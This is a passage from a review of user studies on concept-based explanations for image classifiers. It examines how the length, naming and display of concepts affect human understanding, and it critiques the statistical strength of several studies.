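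In the second part of the study, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, and chose the length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. Some wanted the most correct explanation, while others thought the gain in correctness beyond 16 concepts was too small to be worth the trouble. In their conference slides, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the result as a preference for fewer than 32 concepts, which fits the 73% who chose 4, 8 or 16.

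These answers reflect one particular trade-off between length and correctness, and more people might have chosen 64 concepts if correctness had kept rising steeply up to that number. The most popular answer was also the middle of the five options, which people sometimes choose because it seems like a safe compromise. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect preferences to vary, and suggest that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations if they are more correct. They expect the recognition results to hold for experts too, because ticking concepts requires no knowledge of machine learning.

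On photos where the explanation was right, people in the experiment who were given 32 concepts took 2.7 times as long as people given 8, and were not measurably more accurate. This is a good reason to keep a list short if users have to check every item themselves. The reason is weaker when the model marks the concepts it has detected, as a CBM does, because users can then read the list without searching the photo for each concept.

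### The comparison with example photos

Participants given 8 concepts were 64.8% accurate, compared with 60.0% for those given example photos and 25% expected from guessing. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept-based explanations offer "little to no advantage" over examples. The group given photos also took two-thirds as long as the group given concepts.

The lead of 4.8 points is too uncertain to support any firm conclusion. With 25 people per group and standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points, the standard error of the difference is

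√(23.9²/25 + 30.2²/25) = 7.7 points,

and the 95% confidence interval is

4.8 ± 1.96 × 7.7 = 4.8 ± 15.1,

or about −10 to +20 points. Concepts could be 20 points better than examples or 10 points worse, and the data would be compatible with either.

The calculation again assumes that the standard deviations describe differences between participants, although the paper doesn't specify this. They can't describe single predictions, because right-or-wrong answers with an average of 64.8% would have a standard deviation of about 48 points. If they describe differences between the 50 photos, the interval shrinks to about −6 to +15, which still includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.8 points would require about 500 people per group, if participants varied as much as they did here.

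The comparison would be unfair even with more participants. A computer picked the class with the highest score for the concept groups, while people in the example group had to judge for themselves which class the photo resembled. The choice of photos also favoured the concept groups, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen photos for which the concept-based explanation was right. They hadn't selected the photos for how easy or hard they were to match with examples. On a random sample of photos, the concept groups' lead could shrink or disappear.

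Like the experiments of Kim, Meister and colleagues, the study had no group without explanations. It therefore compares concepts with examples, but doesn't measure how much either would help someone who already knows what the classes are.

### From a finding to a design rule

Later work has also used the figure of 32, but "eight concepts" or "32 concepts" means something else there. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a model's prediction. To test a set, they erase all other concepts from the network's activations and check whether the prediction stays the same. If it does, and no smaller set within it would also work, the set is an abductive explanation. For some photos of ships, "harbour" was sufficient on its own. A contrastive explanation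 is a minimal set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction.

Canizales and colleagues cite the "strict upper bound of 32" and add that participants were most accurate with 8 concepts. Since most of their own explanations have 8 concepts or fewer, they conclude that their method is within the optimal range for human accuracy. But participants were only 1.6 points more accurate with 8 concepts than with 16, and 1.2 points more accurate than with 32. These differences are far too small to establish an optimum with groups of this size.

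The two kinds of explanation also require different things of people. In the Mechanical Turk study, 8 concepts formed a checklist for four classes, each with its own coefficients. In an abductive explanation, 8 concepts form one set that is jointly sufficient for one answer, with no coefficients to weigh, but an analyst may have to read many such sets. For photos that one network correctly classified as cars, one combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive explanations per photo. To reduce this number, Canizales and colleagues select the explanations that apply to the most photos, and find that ten or fewer usually cover every photo on which the network shows the behaviour being studied. Ten sets of 8 concepts could still contain 80 concepts, so the length of one explanation is a poor measure of how much the analyst has to read.

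They also have a reason to prefer short explanations that doesn't depend on the earlier study. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more photos than longer sets did, which makes them better summaries of the model's behaviour. However, one of their three search algorithms looked only for sets of one or two concepts, which partly explains the high share of short explanations.

Other papers give different reasons for using few concepts. *UFO* (2023), a method for balancing how understandable and how faithful an explanation is, states that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32, and uses 16 in its main experiments. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) appeals to psychological research on working memory, which holds only a few items at a time. That argument is plausible when people have to remember an explanation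 and apply it later, as in the forward tests of the previous section. It doesn't explain the results on Mechanical Turk, where the checklist stayed on the screen and the computer tracked the scores.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* also tests the assumption that more concepts make an explanation more faithful. For four of the discovery methods it examines, including CRAFT, faithfulness improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure as the number of concepts grew. For two others, faithfulness rose and then levelled off, and the paper proposes using the number of concepts at which it levels off. There is little reason to show people extra concepts that don't make an explanation more faithful, even if they could handle a longer list.

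A method can search for hundreds of concepts and still show users only a few, provided that those few account for the model's decision. In its automated tests, *ConSim* tried between 3 and 500 concepts per method and often got the best results with a very high number. It showed the simulator only the most important concepts, which probably explains why the large collections did not worsen the results.

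Short lists have also become a goal in CBM design. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) credits the Mechanical Turk study with encouraging CBMs that use only a few concepts per input, and says its participants preferred "a handful of concepts". This overstates the preference, since 54% chose 16 or 32 concepts and only 12% chose 4.

The experiment appears to have no published replication. Panousis and Marcos ran one of the closest later tests, in which 50 participants each judged 30 images. For each image, participants saw the concepts a CBM had used, with numbers for the size of each contribution and colours for its direction, and rated how likely the model was to have classified the image correctly. On bird photos, the average number of concepts activated by each model in the paper ranged from about 6 to 56, out of 312 available.

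Panousis and Marcos averaged the ratings for each model and called the result trust. The share of concepts that a model left unused was only moderately correlated with trust. Their own measure, Clarity, predicted trust much better. It combines the share of unused concepts with the model's accuracy and its precision, the proportion of active concepts that are really in the image. In a regression that included both Clarity and the share of unused concepts, the latter had no detectable effect of its own (p = 0.993).

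This suggests that people care whether the listed concepts are correct, not just how many there are. The result doesn't show whether length matters, because Clarity already includes the share of unused concepts and the models differed in accuracy and precision as well as length. Participants also did not predict which class the model would choose, so a model with highly rated explanations may be no easier to predict than one whose explanations people distrust.

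## Length in rules, features and level of detail

Two explanations with the same number of concepts can take very different amounts of work to read. Suppose a set of rules explains an email classifier, and one rule labels an email "urgent" if it contains pressure and a request. "Pressure" is an intermediate term, which another line defines as a deadline or a threat. The explanation gets longer with more rules, more terms in a rule, more defined terms like "pressure", or the same condition repeated in several rules. An explanation made of weights gets longer with every feature that receives a weight. Either kind of explanation can also use finer concepts, such as "deadline today" and "deadline this week" instead of "deadline".

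Experiments on rules and on numerical features have varied several of these separately. They tested how well people could work out the answer from the explanation, which a computer did in the checklist experiment of Ramaswamy and colleagues, but they didn't use concepts in photos.

### Rule sets

For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote sets of rules by hand and presented them as the reasoning of a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens. Nobody knows beforehand what aliens need, and each question was about a different alien, so participants had to use the rules. The study extended an experiment by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). In one example from the earlier study, an alien is coughing at the weekend. One line defines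 "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and another supports fruit and grains on windy weekends, so a meal of fruit and grains is a good recommendation.

Narayanan and colleagues asked participants only whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues added two tasks: choosing a recommendation that follows from the rules, and judging whether changing one observation would change the verdict on a recommendation. The rules stayed on the screen, so people could apply them without having to remember them.

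Both studies recruited Mechanical Turk workers and excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. This left 452 of 600 people in the earlier study and 367 of 900 in the later one, so the results describe people who can already follow such rules fairly well.

The table shows how many more seconds participants took to answer correctly with the longest version than with the shortest, according to the published regressions. Effects in bold remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

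| Change to the rule set | Lage: meals | Lage: medicines | Narayanan: meals | Narayanan: medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | 8.1 | **9.4** | **30.2** | **26.4** |
| From 2 to 5 terms in each line's recommendation | 4.7 | **7.1** | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| From 1 to 5 intermediate terms | **23.5** | **24.2** | **33.8** | **18.4** |
| More repetition of conditions (from 2 to 5 times in Lage, 1 to 5 in Narayanan) | 2.7 | 5.7 | **9.6** | 8.5 |

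The later study reports in its text that the number of lines and the number of terms had significant effects only for meals, but the p-values in its table show this for medicines instead.

Lage and colleagues conclude that intermediate terms slow people down most and repetition least. Each intermediate term did add the most time in every column of the table, but each repetition added the least time only for meals in the later study. The questions required participants to use every intermediate term, while they could skip lines that didn't apply to the alien. Part of the difference between terms and lines may therefore come from how much of the explanation people had to read.

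People answered more slowly when the rules gave names to intermediate terms. Defining "coughing or checking the news" as "windy" on a separate line, rather than spelling it out each time, added 8 to 13 seconds to response times in the later study and 12 to 15 seconds in the earlier one. Both teams had expected the opposite. The definitions added an average of three lines per rule set. At the speeds measured for ordinary lines, three lines would add only 3 to 4 seconds in the later study, but 10 to 11 seconds in the earlier one. The extra lines may therefore explain most of the slowdown in the earlier study, while in the later one, looking up definitions seems to have taken additional time.

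Participants had just learned an arbitrary meaning for "windy", whereas a concept like "bed" needs no definition, so the finding doesn't show that familiar concepts are a burden. It is more relevant to concepts that users must learn first, such as an unnamed group of image fragments, or bone spurs for a layperson. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity matters, and mention earlier work in which intermediate terms that people recognised sometimes sped up simulation.

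None of these changes significantly affected accuracy in the later study. In the study a year earlier, people checking medicines became less accurate as the number of lines grew and more accurate as the number of intermediate terms grew. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more carefully. Participants in both studies knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they could take longer over harder explanations. In pilot tests with time pressure, accuracy dropped sharply. A busy user might therefore make mistakes with a rule set that only slowed these participants down.

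People also found longer rule sets harder to use. On a five-point scale of difficulty, going from 2 to 10 lines added 0.4 points, and going from 1 to 5 intermediate terms added 0.7 to 1.0. The task mattered at least as much as the number of lines. In the same experiment, answering a question about a changed observation was 1.0 points harder than choosing a recommendation, and took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Lage and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may prefer whatever lets them finish sooner, since this raises their hourly pay.

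### Two weights or eight

A reader can look for the rule that applies and ignore the rest, but in a model that uses weights, every feature can change the answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how well people cope with this in four experiments with 3,800 participants (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; final version 2021). Their model estimates the price of a New York apartment by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. An extra bathroom, for instance, adds $350,000.

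This has the same form as a weighted sum of concepts, such as the explanation of "bedroom". The arithmetic is easier with concepts, because a bed is either present or absent, while an apartment's floor area has to be multiplied by its weight. But participants could read the floor area off the screen, whereas people using concepts must first find them in the photo.

In the first experiment, 998 people saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. Another 252 saw no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model, not from how good its predictions were.

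Participants first saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the real prices. They then saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw what it was, and estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these new apartments were ordinary, and the last two had unusually many bathrooms.

People who saw two weights predicted the model best. Judging by the published statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other three groups, and the gap was about 1.0 in a second experiment with lower prices. Both effects are large. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this last result in an analysis they hadn't planned, but it appeared in both experiments. Evidently, an accurate and complete explanation can leave people worse at predicting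 a model than seeing a few examples of its behaviour would.

**Following the model.** People's own estimates for the ordinary apartments were less accurate than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it. The experimenters expected people to follow the short, visible model more closely than the long, hidden one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second). People did report more confidence in the short, visible model in the first experiment, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant in the second.

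The model priced the most unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. This comparison combines the two-feature and eight-feature models, so it is evidence against showing weights in general, not against showing many of them in particular. Showing the weights made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms.

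Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might miss a model's mistake when they can see its weights. People who had just predicted the model's price accurately may have stuck to that number when they gave their own estimate. The weights may also have taken up so much attention that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew about the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This fits both explanations. It could also have another cause, because the unusual apartments now appeared in random order instead of last. The experimenters measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

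weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, their weight of advice is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The short, visible model had no significant advantage on this measure either.

The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people predicted the model's price, and visible weights again made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Making that prediction therefore can't fully explain the effect. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. This is consistent with the weights having distracted people, but such a message might remove the difference whatever its cause.

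The result on predicting the model matters most for concepts. In the checklist study, accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, but a computer added up the scores. In the apartment study, people had to combine the weights themselves, and eight weights were already too many to combine well. If a list of weighted concepts has no running total, people must both find and combine the concepts, so the list may become too long well before 32.

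### Coarse and fine concepts

Merging concepts can shorten a list without leaving out any part of the photo. For example, a bed, a sofa and a chair could all become "furniture". But their weights for "bedroom" are +4.2, −1.3 and −0.8, and "furniture" can have only one weight. A photo with just a bed would then get the same score as one with just a sofa, and the user would lose the best clue for telling a bedroom from a living room.

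Splitting concepts has the opposite problem. *UFO* compares its method with one that includes headboard, pillow and eiderdown among its concepts for "bedroom". This gives the user three things to look for where "bed" might have been enough. The separate concepts are more useful if the model treats a made bed differently from a bare mattress. The right level of detail therefore depends on both what people can see and which differences the model responds to.

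In crowdsourced experiments, people estimated a classifier's predictions better when explanations balanced coarse and fine concepts than when they went to either extreme. The shortest list of concepts is often the coarsest, so a designer who looks only at the number of concepts would miss this effect.

### What a short explanation leaves out

An explanation can be true and still omit much of what the model does. In a 2013 study of a recommendation system, Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") of explanations. According to Lage and colleagues, the study found that completeness was important for building an accurate mental model of the system. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much completeness improves the accuracy of users' predictions.

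A list of the eight largest weights for "bedroom" would be sound, because each weight is correct, but it would omit 29 concepts that carry nearly half of the total weight. Kulesza and colleagues' finding is a reason to worry about such a list, but the apartment experiments raise a concern about showing all 37 concepts. The two results are compatible if people need to know everything that matters to a model but can't calculate with all of it.

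*UFO* treats this conflict as a mathematical trade-off. The method lets a designer choose the number of concepts, their form, and how closely the explanation must match the model. A concept can be a yes-or-no label, a probability or an unrestricted number. If the concept "bed" has a weight of 4.2, labelling it "present" adds 4.2 to the score, while giving it a probability of 0.74 adds 4.2 × 0.74 = 3.1. *UFO* assumes that people find yes-or-no labels easiest, but includes no tests with people.

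The experiments fixed the number of concepts at 16 for a two-class classifier and at 32 for two other classifiers, and varied the form of the concepts. The table shows the average distance between the model's outputs and those computed from the explanation, so lower numbers mean higher faithfulness.

| Classes | Concepts | Yes-or-no labels | Unrestricted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4.20 | 0.93 |
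| 16 | 32 | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| 365 (20 explained) | 32 | 4.12 | 2.20 |

The simpler form roughly doubles the distance in the last two rows and more than quadruples it in the first. This pattern doesn't always hold for the two-class model, where probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, worse than yes-or-no labels. Unrestricted numbers also did worse than labels on that model, at 15.08 against 7.13, when explanations only had to match the model's top answer instead of all its outputs.

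The loss has another cause besides simplification. The yes-or-no labels came from human annotators, while the numbers came from the network's own features. *UFO* notes that these numbers may contain other information, even about concepts that nobody labelled. The number for "bed" could therefore help reproduce the model's output partly because it reflects something other than the bed. The explanation would match the model better, but a user who looked only at the bed would misunderstand it.

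Two explanations of the same length can also list very different concepts. With yes-or-no labels, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all the model's outputs, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the top answer. Across the six combinations of form and goal, the lists of the ten most important concepts for a class typically shared only one or two concepts. Part of this disagreement arises because *UFO* selected the available concepts separately for each form. Even so, a user who receives "the most important concepts" should know what the explanation was designed to match.

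Because the number of concepts stayed fixed, the experiment can't show how much faithfulness an explanation loses when it shrinks from 32 concepts to 8. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* states that simplifying an explanation inevitably reduces faithfulness, yet for some of the methods it tested, adding concepts improved faithfulness little or not at all. The loss from shortening an explanation therefore has to be measured for each method. Otherwise, a study that compares short and long explanations may also be comparing explanations that differ in faithfulness.

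### Which effects recur

The most consistent effect of length is that people take more time, both for rule sets with more lines and for checklists with more concepts. Lage and colleagues estimated 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per line, which is close to the 1.2 seconds per concept that fits the checklist results. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Narayanan and colleagues measured 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per line. People also disliked length in both forms. They rated longer rule sets as harder, and most of those who chose a number of concepts chose 16 or fewer.

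People were much worse at predicting the apartment model's outputs when they saw eight weights than when they saw two, but longer rule sets and checklists had no consistent effect on how accurately people answered. This is probably because people could skip lines when reading rules and a computer added up the checklist, whereas people who saw eight weights had to combine them in their heads. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same weighted concepts and showing the running total to only one group.

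There is less reason to expect a shorter explanation to improve reliance on a model. Reducing the features from eight to two and showing the weights did not make people follow good predictions more closely, and showing the weights made it harder for them to catch a serious mistake.

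## How concepts are named and displayed

An explanation can present the concept "bed" as a word, as a few photo fragments showing beds, or as a box around the bed in the user's own photo. Its weight of +4.2 can appear as a number or as a bar. These choices change what users have to do with the concepts, even though the number of concepts stays the same. Researchers have tested some of the choices with people, mainly names and highlighted regions, but others are based on designers' judgement.

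### Words, example images and highlighted regions

When a concept is shown as a word, such as "bed", users have to know what the word means and find the bed in the photo. People in the checklist study often overlooked such concepts. When a concept is shown as a set of fragments, users must first work out what the fragments have in common. Highlighting a region means users don't have to search for it, but a box around a red wing could refer to the wing's colour, shape or position.

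Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, asked 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, what they wanted from explanations. In interviews of about an hour, each person saw three of the app's identifications, two of them wrong. These came with four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photos, a list of concepts with numerical weights, and prototypes, which matched boxed parts of the user's photo with parts of other photos. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model. The answers therefore concern the form of an explanation and don't measure whether people could predict the app's identifications.

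Participants were curious about how the app worked, but half said they wouldn't go to much trouble to find out. They all wanted information that would help them use it better. Fourteen hoped to learn to identify birds themselves, seven wanted to know when to believe the app, and four wanted to give it better photos or recordings.

Most participants liked concepts, because birdwatchers identify birds by their parts and teach one another in the same way. They could also check a list of concepts against the bird. One participant would reject an identification if the list mentioned red feathers that the bird didn't have. Four people found concepts such as "white body" and "long beak" too general and asked for birdwatchers' terms, such as "rump" and "wingbars". None of the four was a beginner. A beginner might not know what a wingbar is, so the best word for a concept may depend on the reader.

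Even so, 14 of the 20 participants liked prototypes best. The boxes showed where to look, while the concept list only named the parts. But some prototypes were ambiguous, and one participant suggested adding a description in words. Kim, Watkins and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, a combined design in which boxes on the user's photo open to show the matching prototype and the concept's name. People who like prototypes may also struggle to use them, since participants in the earlier study by Kim, Meister and colleagues often didn't see the resemblances that a prototype model had found.

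*FaCT* (2025) tested highlighting on unnamed concepts. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that expresses a classifier's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Each feature serves as a concept, and the display shows the ten images in which it is strongest. The study made two versions of 200 concepts, one with the relevant pixels highlighted and one with plain images. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale, and each saw some concepts with highlighting and others without.

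Highlighting raised the ratings of concepts from the network's early layers by about half a point on average, and of later concepts by less. Many early concepts are simple visual patterns that are hard to pick out from whole photos. The rating for upward curves, for example, rose by 2.5 points. The chart of this comparison covers only concepts that people rated 2.5 or lower without highlighting. Some of these will have received low ratings by chance and would have scored higher with a second group of raters even without highlighting, so the chart probably overstates the gain. The ratings also measure only whether people saw a meaning in the images, which may not be the pattern the network responds to.

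Designers also combine forms of display. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) showed participants a photo with highlighted areas beside a separate image of the concept, and left them to put the concept into words. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) considers computer-generated images the most direct and expressive form of visual explanation. This judgement concerns what such images can show and doesn't establish whether users understand them better than a word.

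### Cutting concepts out along better lines

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) changed how an algorithm cuts discovered concepts out of photos. They compared their method, HU-MCD, with two older ones, ACE and MCD. ACE rescales its segments and fills in their surroundings before the network processes them, which can distort the result. MCD works on the network's own coarse grid, so its highlighted regions are blocky and often don't follow the edges of objects. HU-MCD uses the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on outlines drawn by people, so it tends to cut out whole objects and recognisable parts. HU-MCD also excludes activations that come only from outside the segment.

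The researchers recruited 41 people on the online study platform Prolific. Participants saw a photo with one highlighted region beside five groups of example segments. Each group represented a concept from the same class. Participants chose which group the region belonged to, said which of the five concepts they recognised, and described those in one or two words. Each person did this 15 times, five times per method. The similarity score in the table is calculated from the words' vectors, and identical descriptions score 1.

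| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognised and described differently from the others on the screen | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

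With 205 answers per method, the matching scores correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct choices. HU-MCD's lead over both older methods is statistically significant. Guessing a single group would be correct 20% of the time, but participants could choose up to three, so the chance level is higher if an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right group. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 20%, which raises the averages somewhat.

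MCD's results show why a concept needs to be distinct as well as recognisable. People recognised half of its concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions, because the concepts within a class looked so much alike. Grobrügge and colleagues made MCD produce at least five concepts for every class, which may have split some concepts into near-duplicates.

The experiment compares complete methods, so it can't show how much of the gain came from cleaner outlines and how much from better groups of segments. Showing the same concepts with two kinds of outline would separate these effects. The experiment also can't show whether people understand the classifier, a limitation it shares with Fel and colleagues' odd-one-out test.

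### Who chooses the name

Different people may give the same group of image fragments different names. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five annotators do the grouping as well as the naming. The researchers first trained a small network to reproduce a bird classifier's scores from only five features per species, instead of 4,096. For each photo, they kept the features that made up at least 90% of the evidence for the species and drew a heatmap for each feature, producing 1,502 heatmaps from 691 photos of 12 species. The annotators sorted the heatmaps into groups that made sense to them, named the groups, and left out whatever they couldn't interpret.

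For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Some of these highlighted the edge of the photo or an unclear piece of background, and others were clear but too rare to form a group. The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps to leave out. Most photos had at least one named heatmap, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the photos had all their heatmaps named. A display that shows only named concepts would therefore often omit part of the evidence.

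The annotators agreed fairly well on how to group the heatmaps. When the researchers paired each group from one annotator with a single group from another, the pairs covered 78% of the heatmaps that both had named. This rose to 91% when one broad group could match several narrow ones, such as "wing" with "open wing" and "body". The annotators agreed less on names: only 57% of the matched heatmaps had names with the same meaning, even though the researchers counted "beak" and "nose" as the same. That is close to the 56% in Ghorbani and colleagues' naming test, although they measured agreement differently. The figure for interactive naming rises to 98% if one name only has to cover part of the other, but this is a generous standard because "wing" then counts as a match for "wing and eye".

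Differences in how annotators name the same region can change what a reader concludes. In one annotator's summary, the explanation for 88% of the photos of black-capped vireos was simply "eye". A developer might well distrust a classifier that recognises a bird by its eye alone, but might have seen no problem if another annotator had called the same region "head".

Giving each network feature a single name would also be a mistake, because the most common group for a feature typically covered only about half of its named heatmaps. These results come from five people and one set of birds. In a later user study on two recognition tasks, Hamidi‐Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021, *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition*) again found significant agreement between participants' concepts.

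Language models can choose the names instead. In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler compared lists of concepts from GPT-4, from people and from ECII, a heuristic program that looks for suitable categories in Wikipedia's hierarchy. The lists covered 45 pairs of photo groups, such as groups showing two kinds of scene. Each list used seven concepts to describe how one group of eight photos differed from the other. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw two lists at a time and chose the more accurate one.

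The researchers analysed the answers of 265 people, after excluding 35 who failed more than one attention check. Each person judged 15 pairs of photo groups, which gives 3,975 choices for each comparison. People preferred the human lists to ECII's in 83% of choices and to GPT-4's in 69%, and they preferred GPT-4's to ECII's in 63%. The paper reports recruiting 300 people but its counts of attention checks add up to 310, which doesn't affect the percentages.

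The human lists had an advantage in this comparison because the people who wrote them had seen the photos, while GPT-4 and ECII received only the names of the objects in them. The human lists also combined the work of three people, starting with the concepts that all three had mentioned. GPT-4 might have come closer if it had seen the photos too. GPT-4's lead over ECII is easier to interpret because both started from the same object names, but that lead varied a good deal between pairs of scenes.

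These choices show which list people thought described the photos more accurately. But a classifier could tell the same photos apart by their lighting, which people might not think to list, and they would still prefer the list of objects. A concept's name has to fit what the model responds to as well as what people see.

Automatically generated names can mislead users. *FaCT* used a program to match its concepts with common English words. The program gave some concepts apt names, such as "balls" and "jerseys", but it chose "flexible" for a concept that the paper describes as limbs, and a user who read that name would look for something quite different. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* prompts a language model to summarise the highlighted passages of text in at most ten words. As a safeguard, the prompt includes an instruction to answer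 "No relation found" if the passages have nothing in common.

### Present, absent or probable

A display can mark each concept as present or absent, or it can show the probability that the concept is present, which users must multiply by the concept's weight. The present-or-absent display is simpler, but it can mislead users if the model uses the probabilities.

Take the email model from earlier, with its weights of 2 for time pressure and 0.5 for a request and its threshold of 1. Suppose the model gives time pressure a probability of 0.4 and the request a probability of 0.6. The model's total is

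2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1,

so it answers "urgent". If the display rounds the probabilities, it marks time pressure as absent and the request as present. The user then gets a total of 0.5 and predicts "not urgent", having made no mistake.

Users can also misread probabilities. A user may take "red wing: 0.6" to mean that the wing is somewhat red, when it means the model is 60% sure the wing is red. Only a test with users could show whether yes-or-no labels are easiest, as *UFO* assumes.

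Designers also have to decide how to show absent concepts. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) crossed them out in *Interactivity x Explainability*. Their 24 participants, all with an academic or research affiliation, tried 12 mock-up explanations for bird photos, four of which used concepts. The basic version of the concept display confused 16 people. Six understood it better after editing the photo and watching the explanation change, and one of them said this showed them what the crossing-out was for. Without a legend, a crossed-out concept could mean that the bird lacks the feature, that the model ignores it, or that it counts against the answer.

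*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUENT, a system that uses pictures to show absent concepts as well as present ones. FLUENT explains a label with a rule written by experts. For example, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee if it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT highlights the green parts and the pollen in the user's photo. It shows what a fuzzy body would look like by highlighting one in a photo of another bee, so the user has to remember that the second photo illustrates something the first bee lacks.

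This display follows the way an entomologist might teach a beginner. Mirhaji and colleagues evaluated how well FLUENT finds the right rule and label, which doesn't show whether beginners can read the pictures. Two details could easily mislead beginners. If a rule requires one of two features, FLUENT highlights a place for both, even though only one needs to be there. FLUENT's confidence scores for the rules also add up to 100%, but they aren't the probabilities that the rules are true. Rules that mention different concepts draw on different evidence, so a score of 80% doesn't mean the rule is right in 80% of such cases.

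### Numbers, bars and colours

Users of a weighted list need to know which concepts matter most, which count against the answer, and what they add up to. Numbers show all of this, but only to people who can interpret them. In the Merlin interviews, seven participants wanted the numbers to be easier to understand, and one asked whether 1.7 was good. Four found the form overwhelming or unattractive. But three liked having a final score because it showed how confident the app was, and some participants with a background in AI wanted even more numbers.

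Panigrahi and colleagues used bars because of such complaints. Bars for +4.2, −1.3, +0.8 and −0.8 make it obvious that the bed matters most, but users would have to add and subtract lengths by eye to see that the total is 2.9. Bars are a reasonable response to what users said, but every concept display in the study used them, so the results don't show whether they work better than numbers.

Colour can show direction, as in Panousis and Marcos's display, but it is less suitable for amounts that users must compare precisely, as people's trouble with BagNet's heatmaps showed. A checklist with live scores avoids this problem by doing the arithmetic for the user.

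### Order and cut-off

Sorting concepts by importance means users don't have to compare them themselves. In the study by Panigrahi and colleagues, six participants said they appreciated this in a version that ranked the parts of the bird automatically. That version also let people hide parts with a slider, so the effect of sorting can't be separated from that of the slider. Designers also have to decide how to sort negative weights. In the "bedroom" list, the sofa (−1.3) comes second if concepts are sorted by absolute weight, but last if they are sorted from most positive to most negative.

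A cut-off can do more harm than a poor order, because users can't see what is missing. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues kept the smallest set of features that accounted for at least 90% of the positive evidence. In the bedroom photo, the positive weights add up to 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.0. The bed accounts for 84% of that, so this rule would keep the windowpane as well. It would drop the sofa and the chair because their weights are negative, and the user would see evidence worth 5.0 for a photo whose score is 2.9. Nothing in the list would explain why the model nearly answered "living room".

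Example images can also make a concept look clearer than it usually is. *FaCT* shows the ten images in which a concept is strongest, and Grobrügge and colleagues used the ten most typical segments. The concept may be much weaker in an ordinary photo, and users who have seen only the best examples may not recognise it. A useful experiment would show one group the strongest examples and another group a mixture of strong and weak ones, then ask both to find the concept in new photos.

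### Everything at once or details on request

An interface can keep the first view short and let users ask for more. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by showing extra information when users hovered over part of the display. Hovering over a concept's bar put a dot on the corresponding part of the bird. In the heatmap and prototype versions, hovering over the picture showed the name of the nearest part.

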